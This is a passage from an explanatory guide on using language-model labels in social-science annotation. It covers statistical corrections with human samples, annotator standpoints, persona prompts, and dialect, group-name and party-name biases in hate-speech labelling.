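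Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, while λ = 0 uses only the human labels. According to *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), the best λ is the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model labels, limited to between 0 and 1. In the example, the covariance is 0.20 − 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.134 and the variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so the best λ is about 0.64.

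| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Human labels needed for this margin without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30% | 0.3 points | (wrong by 8 points) |
| 500 human labels alone | 22% | 3.6 points | 500 |
| Simple correction | 22% | 3.0 points | about 750 |
| Correction with the best weight | 22% | 2.6 points | about 1,000 |

So a model that gets 12% of comments wrong is worth about 500 extra human labels here, which is useful but far less than 100,000 free labels.

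### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists usually want to explain a label as well as count it, for example by testing whether younger people write more hateful comments. Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, does this by giving every text a corrected value to use in place of its label:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Y is the human label, with 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful. R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text would be selected for the human sample. g is a prediction of the human label, made by a small statistical model that is trained on the human sample and uses the language model's label and other information about the text. The method splits the texts into groups and predicts the labels in each group with a statistical model trained on the other groups, because a model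 can look too accurate on texts it was trained on.

The formula is easiest to follow if g is the language model's label. In the example, each comment had a 500 in 100,000 chance of selection, so π is 0.005 and 1/π is 200. A comment outside the sample keeps the model's label. A false alarm in the sample gets 1 + 200 × (0 − 1) = −199, and a miss gets 0 + 200 × (1 − 0) = 200. These values are large because each sampled comment represents 200 comments, so they make sense only as part of an average, not as labels for single comments. The average over all the comments is (30,000 − 50 × 200 + 10 × 200) / 100,000, which is 22% again.

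The researcher then uses the corrected values in a regression, with the writer's age as an explanatory variable. If the model wrongly flags younger people's slang, the false alarms in the sample will lower the values for younger writers. In tests on 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found that the method had little bias and that its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

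A team can get more out of the correction by using the model's full probabilities instead of its labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that this choice affects the precision of the corrected regression.

These methods don't correct individual labels. The team will know that about 22% of the comments are hateful, but not which of the flagged ones are false alarms, so the correction doesn't help someone who wants to train a classifier or delete hateful comments. It also moves the result towards the human labels, whatever their quality. If the annotators consistently misjudge jokes, the corrected figure will reflect the same error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem of errors in the human labels.

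### Why the sample must be random

The correction assumes that the model's errors in the sample represent its errors everywhere. Suppose reviewers have already labelled the comments the model was least certain about, and the team reuses them as the sample to save money. The model makes more mistakes on those comments than on others. If the share it flagged among them was 20 points too high, the team would subtract 20 points from the model's 30% rate for all comments and report 10% instead of 22%.

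A gold set can mislead in the opposite direction, making the model look better than it is, if the team has dropped the comments on which annotators disagreed, because the rest are easier, or if it includes comments the team used to improve its prompt. If annotators see the model's labels first, anchoring will lead them to miss some of its errors, so the correction will be too small.

A team can sample comments about border control at a higher rate if it expects mistakes there, as long as it knows each comment's probability of selection and weights the comment by the inverse of that probability. A comment with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 comments, and one with a 1 in 500 chance counts as 500. Every comment must have some chance of selection, though. If people never read comments that the model confidently labels harmless, the team can't use weights to estimate how many of them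 are neighbourhood jokes.

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) introduced confidence-driven inference. To make the human sample more informative, this method gives people more of the items that the language model is likely to have labelled wrongly, then corrects for the uneven selection. In the version that Baumann and colleagues tested, a small statistical model predicts errors from the labels and the language model's stated confidence. These predictions determine most of each item's chance of selection, but a tenth of the sampling is random so that confidently labelled items can still be chosen. On texts about politeness, stance and bias, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels than the alternatives.

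Sending people only the labels with low model confidence would leave high-confidence mistakes in the data. In this approach, people also check a few high-confidence labels, and each mistake they find represents many others among those left unchecked.

### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

Baumann and colleagues tested both design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference on their hypotheses. Without a correction, model labels showed a false difference in 30% to 38% of the cases where human labels showed none, even when the researchers replaced some model labels with human ones. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced this to the 5% that a significance test should allow. But the corrections also increased the share of real differences that the analyses missed, by up to 60 percentage points.

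Suppose the team compares 50,000 refugee comments from before the announcement with 50,000 from afterwards. If it uses only the model's labels, the margin of error for the change is about 0.6 points, so almost any difference will look significant, whether it comes from a real change in the comments or from the model's errors. If the team corrects the result using 250 human labels from each period, the margin is about 6 points. A false rise caused by the model's errors will then usually no longer look significant, but the team will also usually miss a real rise from 20% to 25%. The wider margin includes uncertainty about the model's errors, which the 0.6-point margin leaves out.

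A labeling method can have a low rate of false findings just because it rarely finds any difference. Random labels produced false findings only 8% of the time for this reason. Baumann and colleagues recommend using human labels alone, partly because 100 of them kept false findings to about 10%, but a study with 100 labels can't detect many real differences either.

Their comparison with 1,000 human labels is more informative. Using these labels alone gave wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used model labels. This is surprising because, in a large sample, a correction with a well-chosen weight should be at least as precise as the human labels alone. Dataset size may explain part of this, since none had more than about 10,000 texts. The 1,000 human labels therefore covered at least a tenth of each dataset, and sometimes more than half,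 which left little for the model to add. A team with 100,000 comments has more to gain from a correction, but it should still calculate the result from the human labels alone and compare the margins of error.

The number of human labels should depend on the smallest change that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise without using the model, the team would need about 1,100 human labels from each period. With error rates like those in the example, the simple correction would reduce this to about 700, and the best weight to about 540. These numbers would be nearly the same for a million comments as for 100,000, because the margin of error depends on how many comments people read, not on what share of the total they read.

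## Whose judgement model labels reproduce

All these corrections pull a result towards the human labels, so it matters who supplied those labels. If a team asks a hundred people whether "There goes the neighbourhood" is hateful, they will disagree, partly because their backgrounds and beliefs affect what they find hateful. A model's label will match only some of their answers, even though nobody chose which.

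### Who finds what offensive

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and racist they found 15 short posts. Five of the posts, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white", were prejudiced against Black people. Participants who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these five as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and conservatives tended to rate them as less racist than liberals did (−0.44). People who believe hate speech does harm tended to rate them as more racist (0.53).

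Race mattered less. Black participants rated the five posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants at 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. A randomly chosen Black participant would have a higher average rating than a randomly chosen white participant only about 58% of the time. An annotator's attitudes therefore predict their labels better than their race does, but few projects ask about attitudes.

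With enough data, researchers can detect many small differences between groups of annotators. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) analysed 136,000 labels from about 8,500 crowd workers. For each group that the posts attacked, they compared each group of annotators with everyone else. They found a significant difference in 46% of the 1,950 comparisons. Younger annotators, for example, tended to see less hate than older ones. Most of the differences were mild, with the same side giving the harsher label in at most about two thirds of the disagreements.

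### Where a model's standpoint comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the web, so it absorbs the views of people who write a lot online. The developer then tunes it, typically by having people rate its answers and making the kinds they prefer more likely, which also builds the raters' judgement into the model.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found signs of both influences. They put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 social groups. The untuned models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. These groups resemble the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated,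 with almost nobody over 65. (OpenAI may have used other raters for its commercial models, so the match is only suggestive.)

The shift is easy to overstate. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the untuned model davinci scored 0.77 with both liberals and the very conservative. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. The tuned model matched both groups less well, largely because it often assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, while people within each group disagree.

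### Comparing models with groups of annotators

Those models are long obsolete, and answering a poll is different from labelling a comment. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran a similar comparison on labelling in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, with 23 open models. They used 43,402 five-point ratings from 971 annotators, who had judged how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five answers with the distribution of answers in each demographic group.

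The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls by 0.25 if the model puts all its probability one step away from people's answers. Without any information about the annotator, the models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by 0.089 on average for untuned models and 0.047 for tuned ones. The 0.047 gap is equivalent to moving 19% of the model's probability one step further from Black annotators' answers. Models also matched college-educated annotators best, and matched men and women about equally well. Untuned models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most tuned models were closest to the youngest.

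Part of the racial gap may come from having only about six ratings per text. A minority group's ratings of a given text often came from very few people, and a model's smooth probabilities fit such sparse data poorly. When Occhipinti and colleagues compared equal numbers of annotators, the gaps shrank, but the tuned models still matched White annotators best.

They also report agreement with Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), whose *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* found GPT-4o and Claude furthest from Black annotators and equally close to men and women. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies took their offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same collection, POPQUORN. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) used a different dataset, on content moderation, and found that the groups closest to the model differed between models. A team therefore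 can't assume that its model leans the same way on its own data.

The gaps are smaller than the ordinary differences between people. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the Reddit comments 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. Of four women who rated one comment about abortion laws, two found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Individual differences like these average out over many annotators and texts, but a model's lean towards one group doesn't, because it affects every label in the dataset.

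### What a single answer leaves out

Suppose 100 people label the comment "There goes the neighbourhood", and 60 call it hateful. A model asked to label it 100 times answers "hateful" every time. Measured against the majority label, the usual standard, the model is perfectly accurate. But it agrees with only 60 of the 100 people, and a researcher who used its answers to estimate how the public reads the comment would report that 100% find it hateful, instead of 60%.

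The 40 people who disagree with the model's label may also come disproportionately from one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 people are immigrants, and 16 of them call the comment hateful, as do 44 of the other 80. The model's label then matches 80% of the immigrants and 55% of the others. If the model had answered "not hateful" every time, it would have matched only 20% of the immigrants. A majority vote among people hides the same split unless the team keeps the individual votes.

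The model's confidence doesn't measure how much people disagree about a label. If the question is which label most people would choose, a model can be right to be 100% confident in "hateful" even though 40 people disagree. Running the model with more randomness varies its answers, but not necessarily in the same proportions as people's.

### Predicting how people will split

A team can instead ask the model directly what share of people would call the comment hateful. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. In 95% of their comparisons, asking for a percentage predicted which texts people disagreed about better than sampling ten answers did. Sampling was usually better at finding the majority label, so the choice of method may depend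 on whether a team wants to predict disagreement or the majority label.

The predictions were still poor. For hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged about 0.36 without examples in the prompt, and for the helpfulness of chatbot answers it was below 0.2. Ni and colleagues also picked out texts on which between a third and half of the annotators had disagreed with the majority. On these, the models' estimated percentages were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the task and the method. Answering "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. (That trick works only if you already know which texts are contested, which is exactly what the models had trouble recognising.)

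Models trained to reason at length on problems with one right answer did better than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons on the contested texts. In a sample of 40 cases where one reasoning model and one ordinary model differed, the reasoning model usually assumed that all annotators would apply the guideline in the same way. The ordinary model took more account of their different backgrounds. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

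Small classifiers trained on thousands of texts, each labelled by several people, often predicted disagreement better than the large models did. A team that needs to know where people disagree therefore has a reason to pay for several human labels per text on at least part of its data.

### Persona prompts

A popular remedy is the persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a member of a given group, such as a Black woman with a college degree. The team can then collect labels from many simulated people. This helps only if the persona moves the model's answers towards those of the real group.

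In tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, personas, which tell a model to answer as a member of a particular group, brought 10 of the 11 untuned models closer to the groups named. Of the 12 tuned models, the kind teams normally use, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. On average, personas moved the tuned models slightly closer to White annotators and men, and away from Black and Asian annotators and women. On offensiveness, telling the model to answer as a Black annotator lowered the score for Black annotators by 0.074.

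The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how the real groups' ratings differed from the overall average and how far the persona moved the tuned models' ratings. If personas worked perfectly, the last two columns would be equal.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift caused by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
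| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that personas trigger stereotypes with no reliable link to a group's actual views. The politeness results and the figure for women fit that conclusion. On offensiveness, though, the Black and White personas moved ratings in the right direction but too far. This didn't help, because a persona that raised the offensiveness ratings generally made them match people's ratings less well. On politeness, the models started far below people's ratings, so almost any increase improved the match, whichever group the prompt named.

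An apparent gain from a persona may therefore have nothing to do with the group it describes. Schäfer and colleagues checked for this with a placebo persona that gives the model a height, a star sign and a house number. If a house number changes the labels as much as an age does, the model is reacting to the extra text. Unlike some earlier studies, they found that gender, race and age had notable effects, though these effects do not necessarily improve the labels.

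Giorgi and colleagues prompted Solar, a small model, with a detailed persona matching the original annotator for each of the 136,000 labels. Its labels differed significantly between groups in 3.3% of the combinations, compared with 46% for people. In the 36 combinations where both showed a bias, the direction and strength of the model's bias were unrelated to people's (a correlation of −0.1). Solar was weak at recognising hate speech, so these results are weak evidence about current models. But making the profile longer doesn't seem to solve the problem, since *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes can reduce agreement with people.

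Another approach is to train the model on real annotators' labels. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) trains a model to predict how people in general would rate a text, then whether a given annotator's background shifts the rating up, down or not at all. This requires data with many labels per text, which personas were meant to avoid.

### Misportrayal and flattening

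Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that such failures follow from how models learn. Web text rarely comes with a record of who wrote it. When a text mentions a blind person, the writer is often sighted, so a model told to answer as a blind person may reproduce what sighted people imagine. They call this misportrayal. They also argue that training favours the most likely answer, which flattens the variety within a group. They consider both especially harmful to groups that others have long spoken for or treated as all alike.

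To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the US, covering 16 identities. Some answered open questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models, the strongest of them GPT-4 as of mid-2023, gave 100 answers for each identity and question. When asked what life in America is like for a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers closer to the imitations than to the real group's answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

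Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. They did find flattening on nearly every question, including the annotation tasks. GPT-4's 100 answers usually covered only three of five possible categories, and when they raised the randomness, its output turned to nonsense before it became as varied as people's answers. They still accept that models may be justified for datasets that would cost too much to label by hand.

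Wang and colleagues' evidence for the flattening is stronger than their explanation of it, because tuning is a likelier cause than learning to predict text. A model that learns to predict text does best by matching the proportions in that text. If 60% of texts continue with "yes", the average penalty is −(0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)), where q is the probability the model gives to "yes". The penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 0.98 at q = 0.9. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, the untuned models spread their probability almost evenly over the five answers, with 92% of the maximum entropy, while the tuned ones reached only 27%. If tuning is the main cause, developers could reduce the flattening by tuning models differently, and Wang and colleagues are too pessimistic in expecting it to persist as long as models learn by predicting text.

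Stereotypes persisted in somewhat later models. *A Tale of Two Identities*, by Venkit, Li and colleagues, audited personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. According to Penn State, where most of the team worked, the personas' self-descriptions overemphasised racial markers. However, a self-description leaves much more room for caricature than a label does.

### Estimating a group's average

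The most favourable results come from asking models to estimate a group's judgement instead of answering as a member of it. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. At least 50 members of the group concerned had labelled each of the 120 comments. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. It was also more accurate than a single person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it.

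A few labels are a poor guide to an average, which makes this result less surprising. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the average of n women's labels has a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 28 percentage points for three women and 22 for five. On such a comment, a model that came within about 25 points would do about as well as three to five women. The comparison is still realistic, because many gold sets have only three labels per item.

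A model can estimate women's opinions well without capturing how they differ from men's, because if the two groups mostly agree, it only has to estimate what everyone thinks. Amin and colleagues tested whether models could predict the difference between men's and non-binary people's opinions of each comment, and people did significantly better than most of the models. In a second dataset, the model's errors grew as the group became more specific, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. As in the study by Ni and colleagues, turning on the models' reasoning often made the estimates worse, because the models drifted from estimating people's opinions to applying a definition of toxicity.

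So a model can help estimate the average view of a large group, but is least reliable for the small groups that are hardest to recruit. A team can check a model's estimates for each group separately, as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does for age groups, but this takes more human labels to reach the same precision. If the team in the last section's example divided its 500 labels evenly among five age groups, the margin of error would be about 6.7 points for each group, compared with 3.0 for all 500 labels together.

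### Small crowds have a standpoint too

The realistic alternative to a model is often a handful of crowd workers, who don't represent the public either. Hakimi and colleagues recruited German speakers through the online platform Prolific and kept the six who passed a test. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, six randomly chosen people will include none of its members 53% of the time. Prolific users who sign up for labelling work aren't a random sample. The same six people also labelled all 5,000 comments, so their shared leanings could not average out.

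Chance also affects the majority label, because most of the gold comments in that study had three labels. If 60% of people would call a comment hateful, a majority of three randomly chosen people will call it "not hateful" 35% of the time. The model in the example, which always answers "hateful", leaves out the view of the 40% who disagree, but it gives the majority's answer every time.

Readers often can't tell whose judgement a human dataset reflects, either. In their audit of 2,667 annotation tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often leave out the annotators' social background. A team can run the same model on texts that known groups have labelled and measure which group's labels it matches most closely, but the team can't test anonymous crowd workers this way after they have moved on to other jobs.

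This argument is strongest for a single project. Across a hundred projects, different crowds will have different biases, some of which will cancel out. But if all hundred projects use the same model, they share its bias. Amin and colleagues, who make the strongest case for models, warn of this and recommend regularly checking the labels for each group.

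## How labelling errors fall unevenly on social groups

A model's biases also affect the people who write the comments and the people they write about. Suppose 1,000 of the comments under the refugee story are in dialect A and 1,000 are in dialect B. In each dialect, 100 comments are hateful and the model correctly flags 90 of them. But it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments in dialect A and 15% of those in dialect B.

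| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments found | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Measured rate of hate speech | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of flagged comments that are harmless | 33% | 60% |

A researcher would conclude that speakers of dialect B write two thirds more hate speech than the other group, although both groups write the same amount. A platform that deleted the flagged comments would remove three times as many harmless comments from speakers of dialect B. Yet 90% of the labels are right, so a team that checks only overall accuracy won't notice the disparity.

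Errors can fall unevenly on social groups because the model labels text in a dialect as hostile, or because the mention of a group or a cue such as a party's name changes the label. The evidence is most consistent for dialect.

### Dialect read as hostility

Labelling errors fell unevenly on social groups before language models were used for annotation. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for toxic language. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. Workers had more often labelled tweets offensive when they were more likely to be in the dialect (a correlation of 0.42 in one collection). Toxicity-detection software made similar errors. Perspective, a detector from Google's parent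 company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. For 20 pairs of messages, the models labelled the African American English version toxic 9 percentage points more often on average, and angry 15 points more often. Eighteen models labelled that version toxic more often and all 19 labelled it angry more often, though the anger gap was statistically significant in only nine.

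For 15 pairs of self-introductions, the gap was 77 points on whether the tone was professional and 69 on whether the writer was educated. These results are harder to interpret, because many people use "professional" to mean standard English. The toxicity gap is more clearly an error, since the two messages say the same thing. But 20 pairs is a small sample, and having each model label them 50 times doesn't make it more varied. Törnberg also created the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so the gaps might be smaller for ordinary posts with fewer of these features.

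*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected labels for 875 real tweets from Los Angeles. Only African American speakers of African American Vernacular English judged the tweets with many features of that dialect. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in these tweets as in the others, and it missed joy four times as often. The exact ratios are uncertain because only three people supplied the reference labels for the dialect tweets, and about a quarter of those tweets had just one label, but the direction matches Törnberg's results.

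Most of this research concerns a single American dialect, but in *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested disinformation detectors on 50 dialects of English. They concluded that the detectors may disadvantage hundreds of millions of people.

### Mentions of a group

Hate speech detectors can also wrongly flag harmless comments about a group, whoever writes them. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on texts written by language models. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, so 85% of its flags were wrong. The detectors misclassified one text that began "Gay people are awesome". *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services also rely too much on group names, too often flag replies arguing against hate speech, and miss hate against some groups.

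Current language models seem to handle plain mentions much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026 on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences with known labels. HateCheck fills in each template with each of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95% on the whole collection.

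GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes such sentences only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points, and most other gaps in false alarms disappeared.

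Automated systems have long mislabelled harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, and these errors fall on the people who use them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that four systems tested in 2021 correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

Three of the four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. The gap was 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM, while the fourth model had no clear gap. For example, Hy4 Preview labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

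The models' labels are partly defensible here, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to somebody, whereas a threat against "that trans person" suggests a motive. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. A researcher using such a model to compare types of abuse would underestimate hatred of women.

The pattern is different for real comments. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on up to 5,990 social media comments. It measured how readily each model flagged comments about each of 14 groups, allowing for human ratings of the same comments and for how strict the model was overall. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model's threshold for hate differed significantly from its usual one. All nine models flagged comments targeting Muslims more readily than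 expected, and most flagged comments targeting gay people less readily. The more capable models generally flagged comments targeting Black people less readily than expected, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily.

Because Sachdeva and Boudol compare the models with people, a difference may come from the people's bias rather than the model's. Results for one model are also weak evidence about another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared moderation systems across 125 groups and found that the systems differed in what they classified as harmful.

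*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no consistent disadvantage for any group. The model OLMo 2 32B rated replies to hate speech, and its agreement with people varied by the group under attack, but no group had lower agreement on every quality it rated. This is weak reassurance, since agreement was barely better than chance on three of the four qualities.

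Topics can mislead a model in the same way as groups. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that political themes were most strongly associated with false toxicity flags. This fits Hakimi and colleagues' finding that border-control comments on TikTok were over-flagged.

### Party names and personal names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether naming a party changes how a model labels a statement. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, to label each of 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. They gave each model every statement without a party name and with each of four party names added, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

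Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely. Adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, ten human coders had also reacted to these two names, but not to those of the centre-left and centre-right parties. The models reacted to all four. The Greens' name also influenced them more, raising the chance of a "positive" label by 46 points, compared with 22 for people. (The 46 is higher than the 13.9 because this analysis takes account of each statement's content.)

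Knowing the party can help in interpreting a text, since a vague promise of an "objective" policy may mean different things from different parties. But if a researcher wants to measure how far apart the parties are on immigration, labels that partly reflect the parties' reputations will make the distance look larger than it is in the texts. Removing party names before labelling is an easy precaution, though a model may still recognise a party by its style.

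Personal names have had smaller effects in recent models. In another experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies and asked models 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. Eighteen of the 19 models called people with typically Black names aggressive more often than people with typically White names, but the average gap was 1.2 percentage points. The models also called people with typically Black names self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group showed a significant effect.

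When the models rated whether to hire the person, the bias was reversed. All 19 models favoured Black names, by 3 points on average, and Arab names, by nearly 8. But writing an introduction in African American English lowered the same rating by 30 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected bias based on names, which is the easiest to audit, but not bias based on dialect. The experiments don't test this explanation, but they show that an audit using only names could wrongly find a model unbiased.

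### From labels to classifiers and moderation

A classifier trained on biased labels can reduce the bias, copy it or make it worse. In the opening example, the model wrongly flagged 135 of the 900 harmless comments in dialect B. If these errors are scattered at random, each harmless comment had only a 15% chance of a wrong flag, so a classifier that picks the more likely label will flag none of them. But if all 135 errors are among 225 harmless comments that use "ass" for emphasis, most of those comments are labelled "hateful". A classifier that relies on the word will then learn to flag all 225, or 25% of the harmless comments.

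Real classifiers fall between these extremes. In 2019, Sap and colleagues trained one on each collection of tweets. The classifier trained on the first collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. The crowd workers had not called any of these tweets offensive, so these errors add to any bias in the workers' own labels.

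The same classifier was more accurate on the African American English tweets (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%). This is probably because the workers had labelled so many of the dialect tweets offensive that the classifier had few harmless ones to get wrong. A team that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured speakers of the dialect.

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers assigned tweets in African American English to categories such as hate and abuse more often than tweets in standard English, and wrongly flagged them more often. Bias therefore persists when a language model supplies the training labels. Determining whether training amplified the bias would require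 comparing the gap between dialects in the language models' labels with the gap in the classifiers' labels on the same tweets.

Tuning can bring the same bias into the models that label data, because it often relies on reward models, which predict which answers people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English, and often scored the mainstream English version higher.

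In moderation, a false alarm can silence someone and a miss can leave someone unprotected. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity detector rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it read their playful mock insults as real ones. They argue that over-flagging and missed harm have the same cause, which is that systems judge vocabulary instead of what a message does. (Two of the three work for a company in online safety, but this part of their argument rests on other people's studies.)

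If they are right, a platform can't solve the problem by setting a separate flagging threshold for each dialect. If it raises the threshold for dialect B until it wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless comments, it will probably also find fewer than 90 of the 100 hateful ones, and the targets of those comments may well speak dialect B themselves.

### Checking each group

A team can find such gaps by calculating the error rate for each group, but it needs enough human-labelled comments from each. Suppose a tenth of the comments are in dialect B. A random sample of 500 will contain about 45 harmless comments in that dialect, so a false alarm rate of 15% will have a margin of error of about 10 points. The team could easily miss the difference between that rate and the 5% for dialect A. This supports Törnberg's warning that checking a small gold set is unlikely to reveal these biases.

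Sampling within each group works better. If a tenth of comments are hateful, the team would need to read roughly 155 randomly chosen comments per group to get about 140 harmless ones. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model wrongly labels 5% of harmless comments about one group as hateful and 15% of those about another. Differences in how often the model misses hateful comments are much harder to detect. If it finds 90% of the hateful comments about one group and 82% of those about another, the team needs about 290 hateful comments per group, which means reading about 2,900 comments per group.

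Swapping names, as Wang and Song did, is a cheaper test because it needs no new human labels. The team can replace "refugees" with other groups in its own comments and count how often the label changes. This won't show which label is right, and some swaps will produce odd sentences, but frequent changes are a warning that the model may be treating groups differently. Sending low-confidence labels to reviewers is less useful here, because Wang and Song found that the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in their errors about other groups.

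The team also needs to correct its figures separately for each group. In the opening example, the model flags 18% of all comments and the true rate is 10%, so a single correction subtracts 8 points from each dialect's figure. This gives 5.5% for A and 14.5% for B, and the false difference of 9 points remains. Subtracting 3.5 points for A and 12.5 points for B gives the true rate of 10% for both.

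### Mentioning dialect in the guidelines

Telling annotators about dialect has helped reduce bias against African American English in offensiveness labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone, and told some of them when a tweet was probably in African American English. Those workers gave such tweets an average offensiveness rating of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 among workers who weren't told, though some may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

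When Okpala and Cheng put dialect information into the models' prompts, the models assigned tweets in African American English to the negative categories more often. Naming the dialect may have strengthened associations the models had already learned. A team shouldn't assume that an instruction that makes people fairer will do the same for a model.

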